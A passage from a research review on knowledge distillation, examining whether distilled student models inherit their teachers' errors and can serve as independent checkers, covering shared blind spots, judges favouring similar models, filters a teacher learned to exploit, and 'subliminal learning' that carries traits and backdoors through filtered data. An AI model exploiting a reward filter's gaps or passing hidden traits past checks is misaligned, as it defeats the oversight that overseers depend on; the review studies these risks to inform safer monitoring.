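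Students inherit good properties as well. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on randomly recoloured pictures, after which it gave a picture and its recoloured version the same label 92.5% of the time. A student distilled from this teacher did so 82% of the time and a control student 71%, although neither had trained on recoloured pictures. When the teacher had not trained on them either, the distilled student did so 74% of the time.

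In another experiment, a teacher was trained to classify faces by gender on data that contained no faces from one of seven racial groups. The teacher was more accurate on average than a control student but did relatively badly on the missing group, while the control student did about equally well on all seven. Distillation made the student more accurate overall but helped less on the group missing from the teacher's data. The student's accuracy became less even across groups, even though that group was the largest in its own training data.

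### Shortcuts the teacher does not use

A student can also match its teacher's outputs while relying on different cues. To study this, Wu and colleagues built images with three cues to the correct class: a photograph, a picture of a piece of clothing, and the position of a box of random pixels. They could remove or scramble each cue separately to see which ones a model relied on. They trained teachers and students of the same design on every combination of cues, for 49 teacher-student pairings, and the students learned only from the teachers' outputs.

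When the box revealed the class in both models' training data, the students learned to use it almost perfectly and largely ignored the photograph, as their teachers had done. But students could also learn a cue that their teacher had never seen. If a teacher relies on the box, and the clothing in the student's images always matches the box, the teacher's labels fit the clothing just as well, so the student can learn to use the clothing.

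In a second experiment, the teacher had learned a hard task on strings of bits, and the student's data also contained an easy cue to the same answers. If the cue was right in every training example, the student never learned the hard task. If the cue was missing from some examples, the student learned the task, but more slowly. Wu and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other data.

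In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) found the same problem with teachers trained on ordinary photographs. Their students had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. In the most extreme condition, every training photograph had a handwritten digit for its species in one corner, such as 0 for spoonbills and 1 for flamingos. The digits in the test photographs were random.

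The digits hardly affected the three teachers, which were right 97% to 99.6% of the time. Students that learned only from the teachers' outputs reached 90% to 92% accuracy without the digits, but only 46%, 32% and 24% with them. Guessing would give 20%. The student at 24% had a teacher that was right 99.6% of the time, so as a checker it would flag about three quarters of the teacher's answers, almost all of them correct.

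Matching the teacher's internal activity reduced the damage. With SubDistill, a method that focuses on the activity most relevant to the task, the three students reached 86%, 67% and 58%. But when students learned to compare questions from Quora, matching the teacher's internal activity made them repeat more of its errors. A developer who uses closer imitation to prevent new blind spots may therefore get a student that shares more of the teacher's.

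### Unfamiliar data

Real datasets contain shortcuts too. In one common language task, models predict whether one sentence follows from another, and they tend to predict that it does when the sentences share many words. "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" share all their words, but neither follows from the other. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) trained teachers with eight methods meant to discourage such shortcuts, then distilled those teachers into students. They used two language and two image datasets and tested the models on both familiar data and data where the shortcuts fail.

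Students generally agreed with their teachers on familiar data but often differed widely from them on unfamiliar data. Teacher and student scores differed by an average of 5.1 points on familiar data and 7.3 on unfamiliar data. Students were sometimes right where their teachers were wrong, but they did worse on average, and they generally lost more of their accuracy than their teachers when the shortcuts stopped working.

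Most of these students were smaller than their teachers, so distillation may not be the cause. The comparison with control students is more informative. The distilled students performed better than the controls on familiar data and almost the same on unfamiliar data. Cheng and colleagues describe the distilled students as more biased because the gap between their performance on familiar and unfamiliar data was wider, but this does not mean that they made more errors than the controls on unfamiliar data. The risk in choosing a checker is that a gain measured on familiar data may disappear on the inputs where the teacher most needs checking.

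Ojha and colleagues compared distilled students with control students and found that distillation increased agreement with the teacher on unfamiliar images. For ResNet18 and its teacher VGG19, agreement rose from 34% to 38% on sketches and from 22% to 29% on pictures repainted in another style, but only from 75.6% to 77.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. This seems to contradict the other study only because the two make different comparisons. Ojha and colleagues' distilled student also agreed with its teacher far less on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

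Distillation raised agreement more on unfamiliar images, but there was also more disagreement to remove, so the larger gains don't show that it works better on them. It removed about 7% of the disagreements on ordinary pictures, 6% on sketches and 9% on repainted pictures. On another of the five unfamiliar sets, agreement rose from 13% to 31%, but this figure varied a lot between training runs.

### Differences that come from chance

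Some of a student's departures from its teacher depend mostly on its starting weights. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled GPT-2, an early language model, into smaller students that answered biomedical questions. Small random changes to the starting weights could make a student's answers less like the teacher's and make students differ more from each other. Twenty students trained from identical starting weights on identical teacher answers were almost alike. A developer who retrains a checker from different starting weights may therefore get one that catches different errors, even with the same teacher and data.

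Cui and Pei also examined how much a single model's answers vary. A teacher may have several plausible answers to a question, but the student is usually trained on only one sampled answer. In one experiment, the students' answers varied less than the teacher's. This would matter to a system that asks the checker the same question several times and treats differing answers as a sign of doubt, because the student might repeat one wrong answer every time. The result may not be general, since the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's in the experiment with twenty students. Training on five sampled answers per question instead of one raised the similarity score between the students' answers and the reference answers from 0.32 to 0.35.

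### Why disagreement is not enough

A student's disagreement with its teacher helps with checking only when the teacher is wrong; otherwise it is a false alarm. Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. The table shows four possible students, each of which disagrees with the teacher on 100 questions and so has 90% agreement.

| Disagreements on the teacher's errors | Disagreements on its correct answers | Student's accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
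|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 90 | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 100 | 80% | 0% | 11% |

The student in the third row disagrees with its teacher equally often when the teacher is right and when it is wrong, so reviewing these disagreements is no better than reviewing answers picked at random. The student in the last row corrects none of its teacher's errors and adds new ones.

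A new weakness in the student may also affect the same hard inputs that the teacher gets wrong. A teacher might take sarcastic praise in a film review literally, while its student just counts favourable words. Both would label the review positive, though for different reasons, so comparing their labels would not reveal the error.

For yes-or-no questions, agreement and the two accuracies together determine the catch rate. If $d$ is the share of questions on which the models disagree, $a_t$ the teacher's accuracy and $a_s$ the student's, then

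$$\text{catch rate}=\frac{d+a_s-a_t}{2(1-a_t)}$$

Stanton and colleagues' film-review classifiers choose between two labels, so the formula applies to them. The teachers were made of one, three or five networks. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures.

| Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
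| 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 35% | 8% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 26% | 7% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 23% | 6% |

These students repeated between 65% and 77% of their teachers' errors. If the errors were independent, the students would have caught about 80% of them. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' reading of the evidence, because it shows that a student can be a loose copy overall and still repeat most of its teacher's errors. There was no control student, so some of the repeated errors may not be inherited.

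When there are more than two possible answers, the same three figures give only a range for the catch rate. For Stanton and colleagues' ImageNet student with a single-network teacher, that range is 30% to 58%.

The evidence that students copy their teachers loosely is therefore compatible with the evidence that they inherit errors. Fidelity is an average over all inputs, and a good teacher gets most of them right, so a small change in agreement can accompany a large change in the catch rate. In Ojha and colleagues' experiment with VGG19 and ResNet18, distillation raised agreement on ordinary pictures by only 1.6 points. The teacher was wrong on 28% of those pictures, and if all the added agreement was on these errors, the catch rate fell by almost 6 points. In the more extreme case of the jet classifiers, distillation barely changed overall agreement on background jets but clearly lowered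 the catch rate.

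## What is known about related language models

Most of the evidence on shared errors among language models is observational. Researchers compare the errors of existing models, setting pairs from the same company, architecture or family against other pairs. Two models in a family may share errors because one was distilled from the other, but also because their developer trained them on the same data or designed them in the same way. Researchers can therefore use these comparisons to estimate how risky it is to check a model with a related one, but not how much of the risk comes from distillation.

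### Errors across hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using published answers from 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm. They computed the rate at which each pair of models gave the same wrong answer, then used regression to estimate how that rate depends on what the two models have in common.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Rate expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
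| Average rate | 42% | 60% |
| Added if the models share a company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if they share an architecture | 7.6 points | not recorded |
| Added if both are unusually accurate | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

The last row combines three of the regression's coefficients. It compares two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average with two models of average accuracy.

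Ancestry appears to matter more on the HuggingFace leaderboard than on Helm. On HuggingFace, sharing a company and an architecture adds 14 points, almost three times as much as high accuracy does. On Helm, sharing a company adds 2 points and high accuracy adds almost 14. One reason may be that HuggingFace lists many models that individuals made by fine-tuning someone else's. Two models with the same architecture may have started from the same weights, which is a different relationship from that of teacher and student.

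Kim and colleagues also report how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that at least one of them gets wrong. This measure is more relevant to someone using one model to check another. On HuggingFace, a typical unrelated pair gives the same wrong answer on 24% of these questions. Coming from the same company and having the same architecture each add about 8 percentage points.

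Some models may also be related in ways that haven't been made public. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. If the regression counts other such pairs as unrelated, it underestimates the effect of ancestry.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and each model's error was the difference between its rating and a human's. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, which could be due to chance. But all the models were compared with the same human ratings, so any peculiarity in those ratings would make the models' errors look more alike.

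### How judges treat similar models

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. The judge then accepts every answer that matches its own, so its estimate of the other model's accuracy is off by

$$P(\text{same wrong answer})-P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones. A distilled checker is usually less accurate than its teacher, but it will still overrate the teacher if the two share enough errors. In the film-review experiment described earlier, the student was slightly less accurate than its five-network teacher and agreed with it on 90.8% of reviews. Graded against the student's answers, the teacher would appear to be 90.8% accurate, but its true accuracy was 82.2%.

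A judge can also assess a written answer directly. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key, and used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's similarity to the judge with CAPA. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small model 41%.

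Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. With that control, the correlation between similarity and marks was at least 0.60 for the five judges with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. This is a concern for distilled checkers, which are usually small. But a judge can give a model higher marks by accepting more of its wrong answers or by rejecting fewer of its right ones, so these correlations don't show what share of wrong answers a judge catches. Goel and colleagues also say they have not established that similarity causes the higher marks.

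### Whether a smaller model knows anything the larger one lacks

A smaller model can correct a larger one only if it sometimes has the right answer when the larger one doesn't. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested this with three sizes of model from each of two commercial families. They asked the models for closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They also asked each model to judge whether statements about these facts were true, and made the false statements by altering the numbers.

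In the table, "new facts" are those that a smaller model produced correctly and the largest model in its family did not.

| Model | Facts produced correctly | New facts | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 7.1% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 0.0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | | 82% | 83% |
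| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 5.8% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 0.9% | 78% | 56% |

Davidson and colleagues attribute these results to distillation, which they describe as approximately a subset operation, in which the student keeps some of the teacher's facts and adds almost none. They list all four smaller models as distilled. But they had no control students, and the figure for GPT 5.4 nano is uninformative because the model gave no correct answers, so it could not have given any new ones. Nano also refused many of the questions.

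The study's data suggest another explanation, which is that models may learn the most widely published facts first. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 come from different companies, and Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate at producing facts. The published rates of disagreement imply that GPT 5.4 was right and Gemini 3 Flash wrong on about 3% of the questions. That is about 6% of the facts GPT 5.4 got right, which is close to the shares of new facts for the two medium-sized models. So a weaker model seems to add few facts to a stronger one even when neither is known to have learned from the other.

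The smaller model's lack of new facts limits how often it can correct the larger one. It may still be able to flag errors it can't correct, because when neither model has learned a basketball score, the two may give different wrong ones.

### Recognising an answer the model cannot produce

Verifying a fact is often easier than producing it. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right only half the time, but when shown scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. To study how this gap arises, Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them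 declined more slowly.

This gives some reason to hope that a student could recognise errors in answers it could not have written. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced only 36% of the facts, but as a checker it would have caught 56% of the altered statements, with a false-alarm rate of 22%. A model can be too small for this, though. GPT 5.4 nano failed to accept 51% of the true statements but rejected only 29% of the false ones, so relying on its verdicts would have been worse than having no checker.

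At least in the Gemini family, the smaller models were worse mainly at rejecting false statements. From Pro to Flash Lite, rejection of false statements fell by 27 points and acceptance of true ones by 4. More reasoning did not reliably help. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 mini from low to medium, its acceptance of true statements rose from 71% to 91%, but its rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%.

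A teacher's real errors may be harder to reject than altered numbers because they are probably more plausible. In a test on the weekly American music chart, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than one picked at random from the top ten. A student that already knows the right answer and then learns a wrong one from its teacher might also accept both. After Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented fact in the training data, models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

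The evidence on reasoning is more encouraging. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher could still point out real errors in solutions that it usually failed to finish correctly. But that teacher was larger than the model it critiqued, while a distilled checker is usually smaller than the model it checks.

### Ancestry or general convergence

Choosing a checker from another family would remove many of the shared errors if ancestry is a major cause of them, but would help much less if ancestry adds only modestly to an overlap among all strong models.

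Several studies compare the error correlations of model pairs within and across families. The table includes two that use recent models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images, and *SynthAVE* is the study of product data mentioned earlier. The table's last two columns convert each correlation into the catch rate it would imply if both models erred on 10% of yes-or-no questions.

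| Study | Correlation within families | Correlation across families | Catch rate within | Catch rate across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 42% | 49% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 54% | 56% |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.30 | 57% | 63% |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 | 30% | 42% |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 42% | 59% |

If the errors were independent, the catch rate would be 90%. Errors shared across model families lower it by 27 to 48 points, depending on the row, and the additional errors shared within a family lower it by another 2 to 17.

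Gorbett and colleagues also measured directly how often two models accept the same false claim. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from each model's internal activity, rather than its written answers, whether it treats a claim as true. The table uses their results only for the three families with several models each, because the other two had one model each and those models were less accurate than average. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in pairs from different families. Since each model accepted about 21% of the false claims, these figures correspond to catch rates of roughly 54% and 57%. With a second type of probe, the rates for the two kinds of pair did not differ. Across the whole study, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair, so which two models were paired mattered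 far more than whether they were related.

Other results suggest that language models in general tend to make similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

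*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Some of this correlation is expected, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

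The overlap in errors among unrelated models also seems to grow as the models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, so that distillation within a company could not explain the result. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models also behave more alike in financial markets. It suggests two possible causes, overlapping training data and training towards answers that people prefer, but does not test either.

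The best argument for the other reading is that models from different families can still be related. Developers train one company's models on the outputs of another's, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined two of these students and twelve models that other developers later built from them, and found that all fourteen still gave responses more like R1's than their original base models did. If many strong models have learned from the same few teachers, that shared training could explain part of what looks like general convergence.

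Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared models without using family names. They collected chat responses from 38 models and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Texts with the same phrasing and structure compress well together. Pairs that scored higher on this measure chose the same wrong answers more often on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

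Models that differed more in style tended to share fewer errors, but the effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou suspect that distillation between models is one reason the models were so alike, but they did not test this.

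The evidence favours the modest reading for an average pair of related models, but it doesn't show how much a student shares with its own teacher. Most pairs in a family are not teacher and student, and two models trained separately on similar data may be much less alike than a model and its imitator. But some of the closest pairs share weights, which many students and teachers do not.

Studies have looked for a teacher's influence on distilled language models using measures other than shared errors, with mixed results. *TokenPrint* (2026) found that distillation moved a Llama-based student 0.10 closer to its teacher on a measure of token overlap. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that a coding model trained on the work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had adopted all of Claude's types of action. But *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that distillation from a 70-billion-parameter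 teacher had left no measurable trace in how small models internally represent true and false statements.

### The missing control student

No published experiment appears to have distilled a large general-purpose language model into a smaller one and then used a control student to count how many of the teacher's natural errors the student inherits. The experiments on jet classifiers and on small models of Shakespeare had such controls, but those models differ greatly from modern language models. Three studies come close to such an experiment.

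Li and colleagues compared language models before and after distillation, but planted the errors in the teacher themselves. When a teacher made a planted error in only 2.25% of its outputs, distillation with forward KL raised the student's error rate by 1.2 percentage points, about half of the teacher's rate. With twice as much training, the rise was 1.5 points. After distillation with reverse KL, the error appeared in none of 6,400 samples. A student can therefore pick up an error that is rare in its teacher, though this one followed a fixed pattern.

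*EchoDistill* (2026) studies natural errors in a model that answers questions about sound recordings. The same model served as teacher and student, but the teacher received clean recordings and the student noisy ones. On questions the teacher got right, the distilled student was about 3 points more accurate than a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. On questions the teacher got wrong, it was about 1 point less accurate (42.1% versus 43.3%). The student repeated the teacher's wrong answer on 34% of those questions, though the comparison model would presumably have given some of the same wrong answers. The pattern resembles that of the jet classifiers, but a 1-point difference is too small to rely on.

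Goel and colleagues provide the closest thing to a control student, though their experiment had a different purpose. They had models with 1 to 3 billion parameters label data for students with 7 to 9 billion, the reverse of the usual sizes. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained more from their teachers' labels when student and teacher had made less similar mistakes beforehand, because a teacher with different strengths has more to teach. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

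Goel and colleagues trained the same students on the true labels as controls. The controls reached an average accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 82.5% for the students trained on the teachers' labels and 79.2% for the teachers. Of the questions that the teacher got wrong and the control got right, the distilled students got 28.1% wrong.

Some of these misses are not inherited, because a second control, trained with the examples in a different order, would also have missed some of the questions that the first got right. The distilled students may also have corrected errors that the controls shared with the teacher, which would offset part of the loss. The students were larger than their teachers, and their training method let them override labels that conflicted with their own confident predictions. A small student that learns from a large, confident teacher is less able to override the teacher's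 errors, so the share it misses could well be higher.

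## Whether filtering or other supervision keeps the teacher's errors out

A developer who wants to use a student as a checker can start by deleting the teacher's wrong answers from the training data. This removes the errors the filter can detect, but those it misses may be the ones the developer most needs a checker to catch.

### A filter that shares the teacher's blind spot

*What to Practice and What to Trust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models that draw pictures from written prompts. Reinforcement learning had made the teacher good at drawing the right number of objects in the right places. The student trained on one of the teacher's pictures for each of 1,000 prompts, such as "a dog below a table". For each prompt, the teacher kept drawing until a picture passed an automatic filter, which located the objects and checked their number and position.

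On new prompts about number and position, the teacher scored 85.4 out of 100. Students trained on its first attempts scored 84.8, while those trained on filtered pictures scored 90.5, so filtering made the students better than their teacher. It helped most with counting, where the teacher was weaker.

But the filter compared only the centres of two objects to decide whether one was on top of the other, so it accepted a cup that floated above a table. The teacher had been rewarded in training for satisfying the same kind of rule, and it often drew floating objects. On 200 prompts about objects in contact, the teacher scored 77.3, while the base model it was trained from scored 94.0.

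Wang and colleagues then ran a two-by-two experiment with 119 "on top of" prompts in the training set. The pictures for these prompts came from either the teacher or the base model. The filter was either the original or a stricter one that required a second AI model to confirm that the objects touched. The table shows the students' scores on the contact prompts.

| Source of the pictures | Original filter | Stricter filter |
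|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.2 | 89.9 |
| Base model | 95.3 | 95.1 |

The original filter could not detect floating objects. This did harm only when it was checking the teacher's pictures, because the base model seldom made this mistake. Of the 119 teacher pictures the filter accepted, 40 showed floating objects.

Wang and colleagues replaced 98 of the strictly filtered pictures, less than 10% of the training set, with floating ones that the original filter had accepted. The contact score fell from 89.9 to 76.1. The score on the general test of number and position changed by only about a point, so a developer who relied on that test would not have noticed the damage. These students draw pictures and don't check them, so the experiment shows that a fault can pass through a filter but doesn't measure a catch rate.

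The same problem affects any filter that shares errors with the teacher. Suppose a teacher gets 10% of its answers wrong, 6% by chance and 4% because of a blind spot that the filter shares. If the filter catches 90% of the chance errors and rejects no correct answers, the error rate in the training data falls to 4.9%. But the blind spot now causes 87% of the remaining errors, up from 40%. These are also the errors a student learns most easily, because they follow a pattern.

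A filter is especially risky if it also served as the reward in the teacher's training, because the teacher may have learned to exploit its gaps. In this experiment, a stricter filter recovered only about half of the lost contact score. It may have missed some floating objects, or the teacher's pictures may have differed from the base model's in ways that neither filter tested.

### Traits that pass through a filter

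In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from training data that never mention it. In their best-known experiment, the teacher is a language model instructed to love a particular animal. It continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal after training, it often names the teacher's.

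The training method can greatly affect how often a student expresses its teacher's preference. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with one training method and 3% of the time with another.

Keeping only the teacher's correct answers does not reliably stop the student from picking up the teacher's traits. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teachers with a favourite animal write solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed every solution that had a wrong final answer or mentioned the animal. Training on the rest still made students more likely to name the animal, by an average of 3.3 percentage points across five models. Most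 of this came from one Gemma model, for which the probability rose by 13.3 points, compared with an average of 0.8 for the other four.

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a teacher's preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions passes to its student through data that do not reveal the preference. The preference passed in seven of eight models, though the shift ranged from less than 0.2 points to about 10. This is the result closest to a checker's error, because a judge with such a bias would favour some answers based on where they appear in the list.

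### Whether teacher and student need the same starting weights

Cloud and colleagues supported their experiments with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. It states that if the teacher has moved only slightly from that starting point, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the training inputs are about. As the student's weights move towards the teacher's, the student's behaviour on unrelated inputs can change too.

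The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Let $\delta$ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

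$$\delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The argument holds only if $J$ is the same for both models, so they must start from the same weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses this one-step case in more detail. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the first step, not a whole training run.

Experiments have since shown that a student can pick up its teacher's preferences without sharing its starting weights, though sharing them helps a great deal when the student trains on the teacher's text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small models whose training histories they could compare. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student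 did, and the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of students did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

A small student cannot start from a large teacher's weights, so the theorem does not cover the usual distilled checker. When the teacher and student were Pythia models of different sizes, 18% of students passed the test, with a median increase of 1.9 points.

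Starting the student from a different model than the teacher gave less protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy experiments, Tang and colleagues found that a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, though the smallest Pythia model acquired little from any larger one. The preference passed even with reverse KL, which had kept out most planted errors in Li and colleagues' short training runs. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* notes that transfer through probabilities is less surprising, because the student sees the teacher's whole distribution. In a related test by Tang and colleagues, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

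Preferences can also pass from one model family to another through ordinary-looking text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes this for positive feelings about Catholicism, the United Kingdom and other subjects. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in such data, so a filter that was too weak may partly explain the transfer.

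Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, still argue that a shared starting point is required. When they added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that number lists carry the trait through accidental features of the shared weights, which would explain why transfer between different models is so much weaker. It does not explain the cases where Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models.

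### Whether the training method causes the effect

Most of these experiments use low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The rank sets how many independent directions of change the add-on allows. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the transfer was an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning.

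Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank rose. Training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly once they used 500,000 number lists. Tang and colleagues found transfer too when they trained all the weights of a small model. The effect therefore does not depend on low-rank training, although low-rank training makes it much easier to produce. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so their figures are better evidence of how much transfer is possible than of how much is typical.

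Nief and colleagues also trained one student with a standing instruction that introduced it as ChatGPT. The student named its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 98% of answers with that instruction, but in only 1% with one that introduced it as Qwen. A developer who tests a student under one instruction and uses it under another could therefore miss an inherited trait.

Researchers also disagree about what the student learns. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour. When they undid the student's change along this vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. Hadley and Gultepe found such a vector only in students whose teachers had received their preference through a steering vector. Students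 whose teachers had received it through a written instruction acquired the preference without such a vector. The main experiments in the two studies used different models, so the steering vector may explain only some cases.

The trait weakens when students teach other students, but it can last for ten generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained ten generations of students, each a fresh copy of the original model that learned from the previous generation's numbers. The teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the usual standing instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, though its internal activity had still shifted towards the teacher's. These figures average three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because their teachers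 produced plenty of usable data, so a typical chain may behave differently.

### From preferences to mistakes

These experiments mostly transfer preferences and other general tendencies, so the claim that a mistaken fact or a faulty step of reasoning could pass to a student in the same way is an inference. It is strongest for errors that resemble a general tendency, such as a judge being too lenient or favouring option B. A fixed steering vector could push every verdict towards "correct", but it is harder to see how it could teach a student the wrong date for a particular battle.

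Some evidence suggests that the hidden signal is coarse. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teacher 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had mostly learned the topic, not the teacher's opinion of it. However, the opinion did matter when the topic was the colour crimson.

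Other results suggest that a student can inherit more than a preference from its teacher. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), small image classifiers learned to recognise handwritten digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing, although they trained only on extra outputs that had no role in the digit task. Amjith and colleagues also cite work in which language models transferred learned capabilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. A developer can't assume that a student trained on error-free data has inherited nothing from its teacher, but these experiments don't estimate how many factual errors it might inherit.

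### Keeping the student close to its original model

Yanagisawa and colleagues reduced the transfer by penalising early changes in the student's output probabilities. They kept the penalty at full strength for the first third of training, then gradually lowered it to zero. The average increase in preference for the teacher's favourite animal fell from 3.3 points to 0.85. A penalty applied only late in training worked less well.

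Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that other penalties can strengthen transfer. When they penalised large changes to the weights, some students acquired a preference that they had barely picked up without the penalty. The two results may differ because a penalty on weights still lets the student fit the teacher's text, while a penalty on output probabilities directly opposes the small shifts that carry the trait. But Feng and colleagues also found stronger transfer with a penalty that keeps outputs near those of the original model, using a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Until someone resolves this conflict, a developer should not rely on such a penalty without testing the result.

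### More weight on true labels

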